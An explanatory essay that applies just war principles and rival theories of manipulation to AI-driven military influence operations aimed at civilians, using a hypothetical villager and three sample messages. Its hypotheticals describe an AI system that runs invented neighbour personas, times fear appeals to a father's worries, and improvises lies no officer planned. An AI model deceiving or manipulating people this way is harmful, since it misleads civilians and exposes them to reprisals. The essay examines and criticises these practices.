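# Discrimination and proportionality in AI persuasion of civilian populations

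## What are discrimination and proportionality, and what is AI persuasion of a population?

Discrimination and proportionality are principles from the ethics of war. Discrimination, which lawyers call distinction, allows those who fight to aim harm only at legitimate targets, which do not include civilians. Proportionality requires that the harm expected from an act not be excessive relative to the good expected from it. Philosophers and lawyers developed both principles with bombs and sieges in mind. AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to write, tailor or deliver messages, or to hold conversations, in order to change what people believe or do. Armed forces have begun to want it as a tool for influencing foreign populations, which consist mostly of civilians.

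*The Ethics of Military Influence Operations* (Skerker, 2023) begins with civilians who live among insurgents. A villager might help the forces fighting the insurgents, but he is afraid. If he saw his neighbours condemning the insurgents on social media, he might dare to join in, or to refuse the insurgents material support. So a military team thousands of miles away writes the posts and makes them look local. In Skerker's example, people write the posts. Suppose instead that an AI system writes them in the local dialect and answers the villager when he replies.

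The team fires no shots, and its purpose may well be good. But it chose the villager as a target rather than affecting him incidentally, and its plan works only if it changes his mind. A soldier who aimed a rifle at him would break the best-known rule of war. It is not obvious whether the team breaks the same rule, a milder related one, or none. The villager may also be physically harmed if he speaks up because he believes others agree with him, and the insurgents then find out that almost no one does.

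### The rules for fighting

Just war theory is the attempt to justify some wars while limiting them. It stands between pacifism and the realist view that morality has no place in war. *War*, Seth Lazar's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, follows the usual division of the subject into the resort to war (*jus ad bellum*) and conduct within it (*jus in bello*). Traditionally, a state may resort to war only if the war is proportionate and the state has a just cause, legitimate authority, a right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, and no less harmful way to achieve its cause. The principles of discrimination, proportionality and necessity cover conduct in war. Necessity permits a harmful act only if no less harmful one would achieve the purpose.

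Lazar distinguishes necessity from proportionality with a case of self-defence. If someone threatens my life, killing her is proportionate, but if I could stop her by knocking her out, killing her is unnecessary and therefore wrong. We judge proportionality by comparing the act with doing nothing to stop the threat, and necessity by comparing it with every other way of meeting the threat. If G is the relevant good an option would do and H is its relevant harm, the option is proportionate if G minus H is sufficiently positive, and necessary if no alternative has a better balance. Both G and H are expected values, since nobody knows the results beforehand, so a one-in-ten chance of killing fifty people counts as five expected deaths.

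Thomas Hurka argues in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) that the goods that count in judging a war's proportionality are mainly those tied to its just cause, such as stopping an aggressor or deterring future ones. If military spending ends a recession, the recovery does not help justify the war. Far fewer harms are excluded, so economic damage does count against a war. Hurka also argues that none of an aggressor's harmful acts can be proportionate, because an aggressor has no just cause and therefore no relevant good to weigh against the harm. Many soldiers and lawyers resist this conclusion. It conflicts with the traditional view, which Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, finds in Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, that soldiers who follow the rules of conduct fight permissibly whatever their cause. If Hurka is right, a government with a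 bad purpose cannot make harmful propaganda proportionate by keeping the harm small.

Israel's killing of Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's operational branch, shows how the three principles apply. On 22 July 2002 Israel dropped a one-ton bomb on a house in Gaza City, killing Shehadeh, his wife, his 15-year-old daughter and another Hamas activist. It also killed 13 uninvolved civilians, most of them in the garage and huts next door, and injured dozens. The Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Salah Shehadeh-Special Investigatory Commission* gives the findings of a government-appointed commission. The commission judged Shehadeh a legitimate target, so it considered discrimination satisfied. On necessity, it reported that planners had considered other methods but rejected them as too uncertain or too dangerous to soldiers and civilians. It found the harm disproportionate in hindsight, and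 most of the senior officials involved said they would have called off the strike had they foreseen it. The commission blamed patchy intelligence on the neighbouring buildings, which had led planners to expect less harm, and recommended no measures against anyone. The state was judging its own conduct, and representatives of the victims refused to appear. Still, the case shows how much a proportionality judgement depends on what planners made the effort to find out.

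### Who loses protection, and what counts as aiming

Discrimination requires an account of what makes a person a legitimate target, and many philosophers base theirs on liability. A person is liable to a treatment if it does not wrong him because he has waived or forfeited his right against it. Hurka compares volunteer soldiers to boxers, who by agreeing to a bout permit each other blows that would be assault in the street. Skerker applies the same idea to deception, arguing that intelligence officers waive their right to honest dealing by entering a trade in which everyone deceives, and that people who plot to violate others' rights forfeit it. A person can be liable to one treatment without being liable to another. A farmer who feeds insurgents may be liable to some treatment, but in Skerker's view he is not liable to be killed.

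Philosophers disagree about how people become liable. Walzer held that combatants lose their right to life simply by fighting. His revisionist critics base liability on responsibility for a wrongful threat, but taxpayers and voters also bear some responsibility for their state's wars. A low threshold of responsibility would therefore make many civilians targets, which most revisionists want to avoid, while a high one would exempt many soldiers who are reluctant or ineffective. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on war calls this the responsibility dilemma. It arose in debates about killing, and the threshold for less severe treatment, such as deception, could be different.

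Discrimination also depends on intention. It forbids attacking civilians on purpose, but not every act that kills them. The usual defence of this distinction is the doctrine of double effect, under which it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect that it would be wrong to cause as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* uses the standard example of two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber hits a military target and foresees, with equal certainty, the same number of civilian deaths. Many people judge the first act wrong and the second permissible.

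In Joseph Mangan's 1949 formulation, an act with a good and a bad effect has to meet four conditions:

1. The act in itself is good or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The encyclopedia adds a fifth condition, that the agent try to minimise the harm. Under the third condition, a harm still counts as a means if the plan depends on it, even if the agent hates inflicting it.

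Hurka's examples show how much weight this puts on intention. Imagine a war to remove a dictator that will kill 10,000 civilians in his country, where he would otherwise kill 100,000. The war saves a net 90,000 lives, which is the figure that matters for proportionality. Now imagine that the only way to save 100,000 of one's own civilians from terrorists is to bomb another country's cities and intentionally kill 10,000 of its people. The net saving is the same, but many just war theorists call the second act wrong. Some, including Walzer, allow exceptions in a "supreme emergency" such as an imminent Nazi victory. Critics of double effect doubt that anyone can distinguish means from side effects without first deciding which acts are permissible. Joshua Knobe's experiments, which found that people's moral judgment of a result influences whether they describe it as intentional, give these critics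 some support.

The ghost-written posts are a hard case for double effect. Terror bombing tries to change civilian minds by killing civilians. The posts aim for the same kind of effect without the deaths, but the villager's false belief is still the means. If being deceived is a serious harm, the posts fail Mangan's third condition. If it is no harm, double effect does not apply to the deception, and only the danger of reprisals is left to weigh. The team does not want the insurgents to punish the villager, so a reprisal looks like a side effect. Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine is harsher. Quinn asks whether people are harmed because the agent deliberately involved them in order to benefit from their involvement, even if the harm itself is of no use to anyone. The team involved the villager in order to benefit in this way.

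### From war to spying

Much state persuasion takes place outside war, where the nearest existing model is just intelligence theory, which applies principles adapted from just war theory to spying. Bellaby (2021), in *Intelligence and the just war tradition*, lists six principles: just cause, authority, intention, proportionality, last resort and discrimination. He drops just war theory's division between going to war and fighting it, because intelligence services work continuously and often have to investigate people before they know whether there is a threat. Each operation must therefore satisfy all six principles. Bellaby also grades the principles along a "ladder of escalation", on which more harmful methods require a graver threat and closer oversight. Discrimination becomes a matter of degree, so a service may use mildly intrusive methods on someone with a tangential connection to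 a threat, but needs evidence of deeper involvement before it goes further. Bellaby developed this framework for collecting information, and it is disputed whether it suits operations that instil beliefs in people.

### The vocabulary of influence

An influence operation is a planned effort by a state or group to change an audience's beliefs or behaviour through communication. Skerker uses this as the broadest available term, borrowing a US military definition that refers to affecting "drivers of behavior". He remarks that militaries keep renaming roughly the same set of capabilities.

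Psychological operations are the military branch of such work. The US armed forces renamed them "military information support operations" in 2010, partly to shed unpleasant associations. The Department of War restored the old name in December 2025 with *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025). The department defines them as planned operations that convey selected information to foreign audiences, including governments, organisations, groups and individuals, to influence their emotions, motives, reasoning and ultimately behaviour. The definition is limited to foreign audiences, but it does not distinguish civilians from soldiers.

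Cognitive warfare is a looser and more contested term for hostile efforts to change how a whole population thinks, not only what it believes on one point. In *Cognitive Warfare*, Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026), two of whom have US Air Force affiliations, concede that writers define the term inconsistently, and note that Congress ordered the Department of War to propose a definition in the 2026 defence authorisation act. They distinguish acute effects, which appear within minutes to days as confusion or delay, from chronic ones, which build up over weeks to years as people's trust shifts. An attacker's long-term aims, they write, include eroding trust in institutions and polarising populations. Most of this happens below the threshold of armed conflict, so anyone who calls it "warfare" is already taking a side on whether the norms of war should apply.

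Attribution concerns who a message appears to come from. In white operations the sponsor is open about its role. Lawfare cites the foreign-language news sites that US Special Operations Command began running around 2008, the early ones of which acknowledged their military sponsorship. In grey operations the source is unclear, and in black operations the message falsely appears to come from someone else. Older usage is less consistent. Government Executive (2005) defined white operations as truthful as well as open, although a government can lie under its own name or tell the truth under a false one. Wikipedia's *Psychological Operations (United States)* defines grey to include messages that seem to come from "an indigenous, non-hostile source", which could also cover posts that appear to come from the villager's neighbours. Whether the apparent sender is false is a clearer test, and by that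 test the posts are black.

### What AI changes

The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) described a list of technology that US Special Operations Command hopes to buy within five to seven years, which includes machine-learning software to create and distribute propaganda overseas, to "influence foreign target audiences" and "suppress dissenting arguments". The list is not evidence of a working system. Wasickanin's *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare* (2026) reports that the army's reformed qualification course, whose first class graduated in April 2026, already includes AI for generating "relevant solutions at speed". The course has also shifted from messaging large populations to influencing the decisions of enemy commanders, so not all of this activity targets civilians.

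The most obvious change AI makes to the persuasion of civilians is lower cost. Influence operations were already cheap compared with bombing, but a human team could write only so many posts and had to decide which villages were worth the effort. A language model produces the ten-thousandth post for about as little as the first. This removes a practical limit, unrelated to ethics, on how many people an operation could reach.

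AI can also tailor messages to each person, whereas a leaflet reads the same to everyone who picks it up. A model with access to a man's posts can write about his shop or his brother in the army. This could help with discrimination, because a system that can single people out could also be told to leave out children, which a leaflet drop cannot do. But the same posts also reveal what the man is afraid of, which the messages could exploit.

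Unlike broadcasts and leaflets, an AI system can also answer a villager's objections, for as long as he wants to argue. Its replies depend on what he has just said, so no officer can approve the text in advance. This is a difficulty for Skerker, who wants senior officers to scrutinise any communication that is deceptive or likely to stir up hatred or fear.

Propagandists have long invented personas, but a small team can keep only a few consistent. Software can maintain a whole street of invented neighbours who have histories and disagree with one another. The villager is deceived even if every statement about the insurgents is true, because he counts these neighbours when judging whether it is safe to speak, and they do not exist.

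Finally, the system can run without a human reading each message. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) takes as its model the US definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A persuasion system that chooses its own recipients and writes its own replies has the same structure, though it is not a weapon in that sense. Proportionality requires somebody to estimate the harm beforehand. The operators of such a system might not know what it had told anyone, which would make that estimate difficult, as it was for the planners in Gaza, who did not know enough about who was in the huts.

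Experiments are needed to measure how far these abilities move opinion. The moral question is whether we can use discrimination and proportionality, principles taken from the ethics of war and spying, to distinguish permissible from impermissible AI persuasion of civilians, or whether the villager needs some other kind of protection.

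## When does influencing a person's beliefs wrong that person?

Discrimination and proportionality limit harm, so they apply to persuasion only if persuading someone can harm or wrong him. Usually it does neither. People depend on one another for most of what they know, and a friend who argues a villager out of helping insurgents does not harm or wrong him. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a paper on persuasive AI, the philosopher Robin McKenna borrows a definition of rational persuasion from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. In rational persuasion, the speaker gives the listener only reasons, the listener changes his attitude because he recognises some of them, and the speaker intends all of this. Coercion, at the other extreme, leaves a person only one sensible option. Philosophers usually look for manipulation between the two, but much harmless influence is also found there, such as dressing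 smartly for an interview.

Philosopher Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; last revised March 2026) separates two questions: which influences are manipulative, and when and why manipulation is wrong. The answer to one limits the possible answers to the other. If manipulation included every influence except reasoning and coercion, and were always wrong, then reasoning would be the only permissible way to influence people, coercion aside.

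Three messages will help compare the rival definitions. Suppose the villager keeps a shop, an army wants him to stop supplying the insurgents, and the army's AI system has read everything he has posted online.

- *The selected facts.* Under its own name, the army sends him true figures on what the insurgents' levies cost shopkeepers like him. The system leaves out the fact that insurgents have burned the shops of people who refused to pay, because it would weaken the case.
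- *The invented neighbour.* A man called Karim, who seems to live two streets away, writes that the insurgents shot a schoolteacher in the next valley. They did shoot her, but Karim does not exist.
- *The fear appeal.* The system infers from the villager's posts that he sleeps badly and worries about his teenage son. Late at night the army sends him, under its own name, a vivid account of insurgents taking boys from their homes. Such kidnappings do happen, but rarely in his district.

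### Getting round a person's reasoning

On one natural view, manipulation bypasses reasoning altogether. The example that best supports this view is subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it, in which a flash of text makes viewers want a drink without thinking about it. Noggle remarks that such techniques almost certainly work far less well than their reputation suggests. If manipulation requires a complete bypass, guilt trips do not qualify, and neither do the three messages, since each gives the villager something to think about.

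A looser version of the definition counts an influence as manipulation if it brings anything non-rational into a person's deliberation. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". On this version the fear appeal looks manipulative, because it works through dread and reaches the villager when he is tired. But this version covers too much. J. S. Blumenthal-Barby, who has written on influences between reason and coercion in health care, gives the example of graphic pictures of what smoking does. These do not seem manipulative, even if the smoker learns nothing new from them. We could reply that some appeals to emotion are rational, but then we would need a way to identify them, which the definition was supposed to provide.

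Massimo Renzo's 2025 work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length, starts from the opposite idea, that a manipulator makes use of the target's reasoning. The manipulator intentionally interferes with the target's efforts to respond to his reasons, so that the target either fails to do what he has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. This account covers the selected facts, because the villager may reason perfectly well from the figures, but the army has kept from him the fact that bears most directly on whether refusing to pay is wise. It is hard to say, however, which reasons count. The villager's safety may favour paying the insurgents while justice favours refusing. An army that hides the danger interferes with his response to the first reason and might claim to be helping him respond to the second.

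### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how he makes them. An influence is covert if the person is not conscious of it and could not easily become so. A manipulator may deceive, but can also play on emotions, or on biases such as the tendency to follow a crowd. The paper is mainly concerned with online advertising, and one of its examples is a psychiatrist whose advertisements appear only to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they are thought to feel worst.

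The fear appeal has the same structure. The villager can see who sent it, but not that a system used his posts to choose its topic and timing. The invented neighbour, Karim, also counts as manipulation, because the army hides its role and exploits the villager's tendency to go along with people around him. The selected facts are harder to classify. The villager cannot see what the army left out, but his interest in what things cost his shop is hardly a weakness, and Susser and colleagues do not regard purely informational prompts, such as nutrition labels, as manipulative.

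The main objection is that some manipulation happens in full view. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects several cases. In one, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, which Klenk takes from Vladimir Krstić and a co-author, Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. Those soldiers knew that the promise was false and that its purpose was to sow distrust. But white soldiers could not be sure that the Black soldiers knew this, or that other white soldiers were not racists. As Krstić and his co-author tell it, distrust spread until the Americans withdrew the Black units, even though the scheme did not require anybody to believe the promise.

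Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, then whether it has happened depends on whether the target noticed. That seems to put some of the blame on targets who could have noticed, and it may encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. This objection is less damaging than the examples, because Susser and colleagues distinguish attempting to manipulate from succeeding. A manipulator whose target notices can still have done wrong, just as a poisoner has if the victim pours away the drink. The guilt trip is harder to explain away. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to do this openly have usually tried to hide it and failed, but that does not fit a father whose daughter has always known what he is doing.

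### Trickery and pressure

Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The model case is Shakespeare's Iago, who leads Othello into false beliefs and groundless jealousy.

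On this account, the invented neighbour, Karim, is a trick even though what he reports is true, because the villager falsely believes that he exists. The selected facts are all true, but they draw the villager's attention away from the burned shops. Whether the fear appeal is manipulative depends on how much danger the villager's son is in. If insurgents took a boy from the village every week, terror would be appropriate, and the message would not be manipulative even though the system had timed it to reach the villager at his weakest. The appeal is manipulative here because the fear is out of proportion to the actual danger.

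Philosophers disagree about whose standard determines whether influence is manipulative. For Noggle in 1996, and for Claudia Mills, manipulators offer what they themselves regard as faulty, while Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard. An officer who sincerely but wrongly believes that the boy is in great danger would be a manipulator only by Hanna's standard. Noggle's and Mills's standard is awkward to apply to an AI system, which may have no view on how frightened a father ought to be.

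Trickery does not explain nagging, peer pressure or emotional blackmail, whose targets may have no false beliefs. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King treated such cases as pressure that falls short of coercion. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient, still unconvinced, takes it to stay on good terms with her. None of the three messages is manipulative in this way as it stands. The fear appeal warns of what the insurgents might do, and the army is not proposing to make the villager worse off. That would change if Karim added that the whole street had noticed who still served insurgents, or if the system wrote every night until the villager gave in. Software can keep nagging long after a person would have tired. Most defenders of the pressure account claim only that some manipulation works this way, since a conjuror's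 misdirection puts no pressure on anyone.

In 1978 Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition covers more cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. In a 2025 book, Noggle suggests that they all involve a mistake. Trickery makes people adopt a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure makes them act against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts the claim about pressure, with some reason. A villager who gives in to nightly messages may have sensibly decided that he values a quiet life more than keeping the insurgents as customers.

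### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own definition covers both open guilt trips and hidden tricks. A manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons for doing so. The manipulator picks the method for its effect, and any reason it reveals is a by-product. Klenk originally called this disregard carelessness. He now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the older term suggested laziness, and many manipulators scheme carefully.

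On this definition, the wording of a message matters less than how the sender chose it. Suppose the system tried thousands of versions and kept whichever made the most shopkeepers stop supplying the insurgents. All three messages would then be manipulative, including the accurate figures, because the army would have sent something different if that had worked better. Now suppose officers allowed only messages that gave shopkeepers real reasons to stop. The selected facts might then be acceptable. So might the invented neighbour, if the officers used Karim only to get people to listen to a true report. This last result is odd, because either way the villager believes in a man who does not exist, so indifference to reasons cannot be the only thing wrong with such a message.

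The definition is also very broad. Parents who distract a small child count as manipulating the child, and Klenk allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation. He accepts this breadth because he does not define manipulation as wrong and suspects that it is often permissible. A message that meets his definition may still be justified.

| Account of manipulation | Selected facts | Invented neighbour | Fear appeal |
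|---|---|---|---|
| Complete bypass of reasoning | No | No | No |
| Interference with reasons (Renzo) | Yes, if the army meant the omission to skew his judgement | Yes, if the army meant the false name to skew his judgement | Yes, if the army meant the fear to skew his judgement |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Yes, if the missing fact matters | Yes | Only if the fear exceeds the danger |
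| Pressure | No | Only if Karim adds a hint of disapproval | Only if it turns into nagging |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Depends on how the army chose it | Depends on how the army chose it | Depends on how the army chose it |

Perhaps no definition of manipulation will fit every case. Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation is a cluster of features, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and lack of transparency, and that it has no sharp boundary because many of these features come in degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether it is a problem. In the case of the invented neighbour, that feature is deception.

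### Why deception is thought wrong, and whose name is on the message

In *Influence, War, and Ethics*, Cibralic (2023) gives several reasons why lying is wrong, most of them from Mills. A lie damages what Mills calls a person's "mental furniture", even if the false belief never causes him any trouble. Lying also often violates trust, and it shows a character flaw that matters in people who govern. Cibralic adds Hannah Arendt's point that deception exploits human fragility. Mills's argument from trust concerns elected representatives and their public, so it applies less strongly to a foreign army that the villager never trusted. But he trusted Karim, as he would any neighbour, and the army used that trust.

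Cibralic would judge influence by whether speakers lie about who they are, and whether their information is true, accurate and not misleading. Many people would object instead to foreign interference. The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin argued that Russian social media posts corrupted debate before the 2016 US election because Russians had written them while pretending to be American. Cibralic, who also rejects war as a model for influence outside armed conflict, agrees with Ohlin that the pretence matters, but not that the nationality does. Foreign posts spread only because Americans chose to share them. Ideas cross borders in both directions, so it is often impossible to say whether an opinion is foreign or domestic. A right-wing American who poses as a liberal online practises the same deception without being foreign. By this reasoning, Karim would be no better if the villager's own government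 had invented him.

A speaker's identity matters because people use it to judge reliability. A reader who knows that an argument about gun control comes from a lobbyist for the National Rifle Association can discount it or check it elsewhere. Anonymity does less damage than a false name, because the reader of an anonymous post knows that he doesn't know who wrote it. But a speaker who withholds his identity can still deceive readers if he knows they will take him for someone else.

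Cibralic does not think lying about one's identity is always wrong, and she offers two cases in which it is arguably justified. In one, government employees infiltrate violent extremist forums under false identities and use only true information to make members question their beliefs. In the other, US officials give Latin American media accurate information about Chinese activities but hide their own role, because people there would distrust anything they knew came from the US government. She considers whether a false identity manipulates people only when it undermines their capacity to decide, or whether it nearly always manipulates them but is sometimes permissible.

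The Latin American case does not fit well with Cibralic's own argument. She grants that the United States has earned its bad reputation in the region. Readers who discount its statements are therefore using the speaker's identity just as she thinks they can, and the officials deprive them of that check. The extremist forum case is easier to defend, since the forum's members are violent and the employees are trying to lead them away from violence. But that defence depends much less on whether the messages are true than on who the targets are and what the deception is for.

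Cibralic holds that accurate information is less worrying whatever the motive behind it. She answers the objection that an enemy could use truths to push a divided society into violence by saying that the effects of information are hard to predict, and that some risk is worth accepting for an environment in which people tell the truth. Her position therefore depends heavily on what counts as "not misleading". Every figure the army sent the shopkeeper is correct, but whether together they mislead him depends on what he needed to know. Cibralic expects some kind of authority to draw such distinctions case by case, but in an influence operation that authority will usually be the side doing the persuading. McKenna foresees a similar problem for any rule on persuasive AI that refers to truth, balance or good intentions, because people who distrust a vaccine, for example, will also deny that the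 campaign for it meets the rule.

### Can a good purpose redeem manipulation?

Few philosophers think manipulation is never justified. Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city and an interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. Most people would allow this. One explanation is that manipulation is always wrong to some extent (*pro tanto*), but the lives saved outweigh the wrong. Another is that manipulation is only presumed to be wrong (*prima facie*), and a case like this defeats the presumption, so the interrogator does nothing wrong.

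The explanations have different implications if the interrogator also has an honest method that would work as well. He has a moral reason to use it if the wrong of manipulation is merely outweighed, but not if the presumption against manipulation has gone. This matters for the principle of necessity, which requires the least harmful means and so does not apply to manipulation that is not wrong at all. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that misdirection in a game is not wrong, while other manipulation is wrong but sometimes justified. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad, since people constantly use it to calm each other's insecurities and get past awkward moments. That is plausible for the small kindnesses he counts as manipulation, but Karim's case is not one of them.

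Susser and colleagues hold that even kindly manipulation harms its target, because it harms the way he decides rather than the outcome. This would apply to an army that manipulates the villager on the grounds that he will be better off without the insurgents. Someone whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight would be glad, but he might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. Susser and colleagues accept that a benefit such as saving the target's life could outweigh the harm, though they expect such cases to be rare. Renzo reaches a similar view through Kant's prohibition on using people merely as means. A manipulator makes the target's own reasoning serve an end that the manipulator has imposed, even when that end is the target's happiness.

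Sarah Buss disagrees that autonomy is at stake. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since courtship is full of it. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, also contends that a person can be manipulated and fully autonomous, so only empirical tests could show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Even if these critics are right, the villager still has the simpler complaint that Karim gave him false evidence about whether it was safe to speak. This left him free to choose but less able to get what he wants.

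Deciding for other people what they would want if they were thinking clearly is also dangerous. Sarah Skwire criticised the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller for calling sales practices manipulative because customers made choices that the economists thought irrational. She thought this showed contempt for poorer people's decisions. An army would make the same mistake if it assumed that villagers could support the insurgents only if insurgent propaganda had fooled them, and it might then see its own manipulation as correcting their error.

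The terrorist also differs from the villager in that she planted the bomb. Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that it wrongs people only when it infringes some independent right of theirs. If Gibert is right, we need to know which rights the villager has and whether he has done anything that makes him liable to deception.

### Who is the manipulator when a machine writes the message?

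Most of these definitions refer to the manipulator's intentions. Suppose officers asked the system to reduce supplies to the insurgents, and it found by trial and error that late-night messages to fathers about their sons worked best. Nobody told it to frighten the fathers. Noggle discusses an algorithm of this kind and several possible responses. We could drop intention from the definition of manipulation, or keep it and conclude that no manipulation took place. We could also say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or trace the manipulation back to designers who did not take enough care to prevent it.

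McKenna treats AI as a technology of persuasion and attributes the persuading to the people who deploy it, since they have intentions and, he assumes, the system does not. Sometimes they will not know what reasons the system is giving, but he suggests that it may be enough for them to intend that people change their minds for some reason it provides. If that is enough to credit operators with rational persuasion when they have not read the messages, it should also be enough to hold them responsible for manipulation. Baron similarly holds that, for human manipulators, it is enough to aim at getting people to do what one wants while being reckless about how one does it. Officers who order a result and never look at the messages fit that description.

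Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, raises the harder case of influence that emerges from a conversation without any identifiable human intention. Generative models sometimes mislead users although nobody designed them to. In a state's campaign, somebody has decided to change people's minds, but perhaps nobody has intended the method. For example, while arguing with the villager, the system might claim to have lost a brother to the insurgents, a lie that no officer planned. Noggle's (1996) definition requires an attempt to induce something faulty, so there may be no manipulator at all. On Klenk's definition, the officers are manipulators if they did not care whether the system gave real reasons. This is a considerable advantage when judging automated campaigns, because otherwise a commander could escape the charge by knowing less about what the system does.

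### Can a flood of accurate arguments be manipulative?

In 2024, Luciano Floridi wrote about "hypersuasion", which Klenk defines as influence that is irresistible and overpowering, yet cheap and easy to deploy at scale. McKenna considers this alarmist. He argues that people are careful about whom they trust and that attempts at political persuasion usually have small effects, so there may be limits to how persuadable anyone is. The experiments he relies on end in 2024 and used models much weaker than today's, so they do not show how persuasive AI is now, but his main worry does not depend on that.

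McKenna imagines a system that produces only genuine arguments, for conclusions that its operators believe. He sees nothing irrational in someone changing their mind after hearing these arguments, because that person has responded to evidence. He worries instead about the effect on what he calls the "marketplace of arguments". Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and no one can think of them all, so people rely on others for a roughly representative sample. Because AI produces arguments so easily, a few powerful actors could supply as many as they liked for one side and crowd out the rest. McKenna compares such systems to the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument for money and had a reputation for arguing any case. He stresses that only a handful of companies can build leading models, but an army could use a model that someone else had built.

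Such a flood can trick the villager even if each message meets Mitchell and Douglas's definition of rational persuasion, because he weighs the arguments together. If he has heard forty good points against the insurgents and two in their favour, he may reasonably conclude that the case against them is much stronger. If that conclusion is false and the army created the imbalance to lead him to it, the army has tricked him in Noggle's sense without telling him anything untrue. If the army signs all forty messages, he can allow for the imbalance, as a juror can after hearing only the prosecution. But he can't if the army sends them under the names of forty invented neighbours, because he takes them for independent opinions.

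A sender who signs every message can still send so many that the other side goes unheard. Individual listeners may then be unable to point to a message that wronged them, even though the public has missed part of the debate.

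## What do armed forces and intelligence services permit themselves?

Under US rules, whether an American officer may write to the shopkeeper while posing as Karim depends on where the shopkeeper lives, which office the officer works in, and whether the US government ever intends to acknowledge sending the message. The officer does not first have to define manipulation. Other countries use different criteria, but these are seldom the ones philosophers would use.

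### Informing and influencing

The U.S. Army's *ADP 3-13* (2023), a manual on the military use of information, classifies everything the Army communicates by whether the sender intends to inform people or to influence them.

Informing is mainly the work of public affairs staff, who address soldiers, the American public and foreign publics. They must tell the truth, give a balanced account and deal openly with embarrassing facts, leaving audiences to "make their own decisions". This standard is at least as demanding as the rational persuasion Mitchell and Douglas describe, since public affairs staff are not supposed to press a point of view at all. The manual's reasons for honesty are largely practical. People who catch the Army deceiving them stop trusting it, and anything soldiers tell a foreign town may reach the whole world.

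Influencing means shaping the opinions, attitudes and ultimately the behaviour of enemies and other foreigners. The manual lists three things for commanders to consider first: the unplanned psychological effects of their operations, their knowledge of the local language and culture, and their legal authority. The equivalent list for informing begins with "Tell the truth", but the list for influencing does not include that instruction. The omission does not permit lying, and an army known for lying will struggle to persuade anyone. However, the chapter contains no rule against lying to civilians.

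The deception discussed in the manual is meant to mislead decision makers in hostile armed forces, paramilitaries or violent extremist organisations. This limit resembles discrimination, but the manual explains it by how a deceived commander can help the operation, such as by sending his reserves to the wrong place, rather than by anything that makes him liable to deception. Its main example is the Allied invasion of Normandy in 1944. General George Patton, in command of a fictitious army group, gave speeches and press conferences to make the Germans expect a landing near Calais. Civilians who believed the reports were misled as bystanders, whereas Karim's message works only if the shopkeeper himself believes it.

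The manual also uses different words for what the two sides do. It describes propaganda as something "threats" use, and defines disinformation as "incomplete, incorrect, or out of context information" deliberately used to influence people. By that definition the selected facts are disinformation, because the army deliberately left out the burned shops. Yet the official definition of a psychological operation includes conveying "selected information". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, is more even-handed and says that a government's own speeches and press releases can be propaganda.

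### Who approves a message

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Information Support Operations*, doctrine from 2014, sets out how psychological operations are approved. A regional commander proposes a programme that specifies objectives, audiences, themes to stress and avoid, means of delivery and attribution. The secretary of defense approves the programme, and a separate order allows the commander to carry it out. Staff then design each "series", a set of messages and actions that pursue one objective with one audience. A commander with authority delegated by the secretary must approve each series before production begins. In peacetime, the US ambassador to a country can restrict such operations there.

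Analysts examine how readily they can influence each audience, whether hostile, friendly or neutral, and how far it could advance the objective. Their country studies identify "vulnerabilities". A philosopher who relied on liability would instead ask what people had done to lose their protection. A frightened neutral shopkeeper on the insurgents' supply route is therefore an excellent target by the analysts' criteria but a poor one by the philosopher's.

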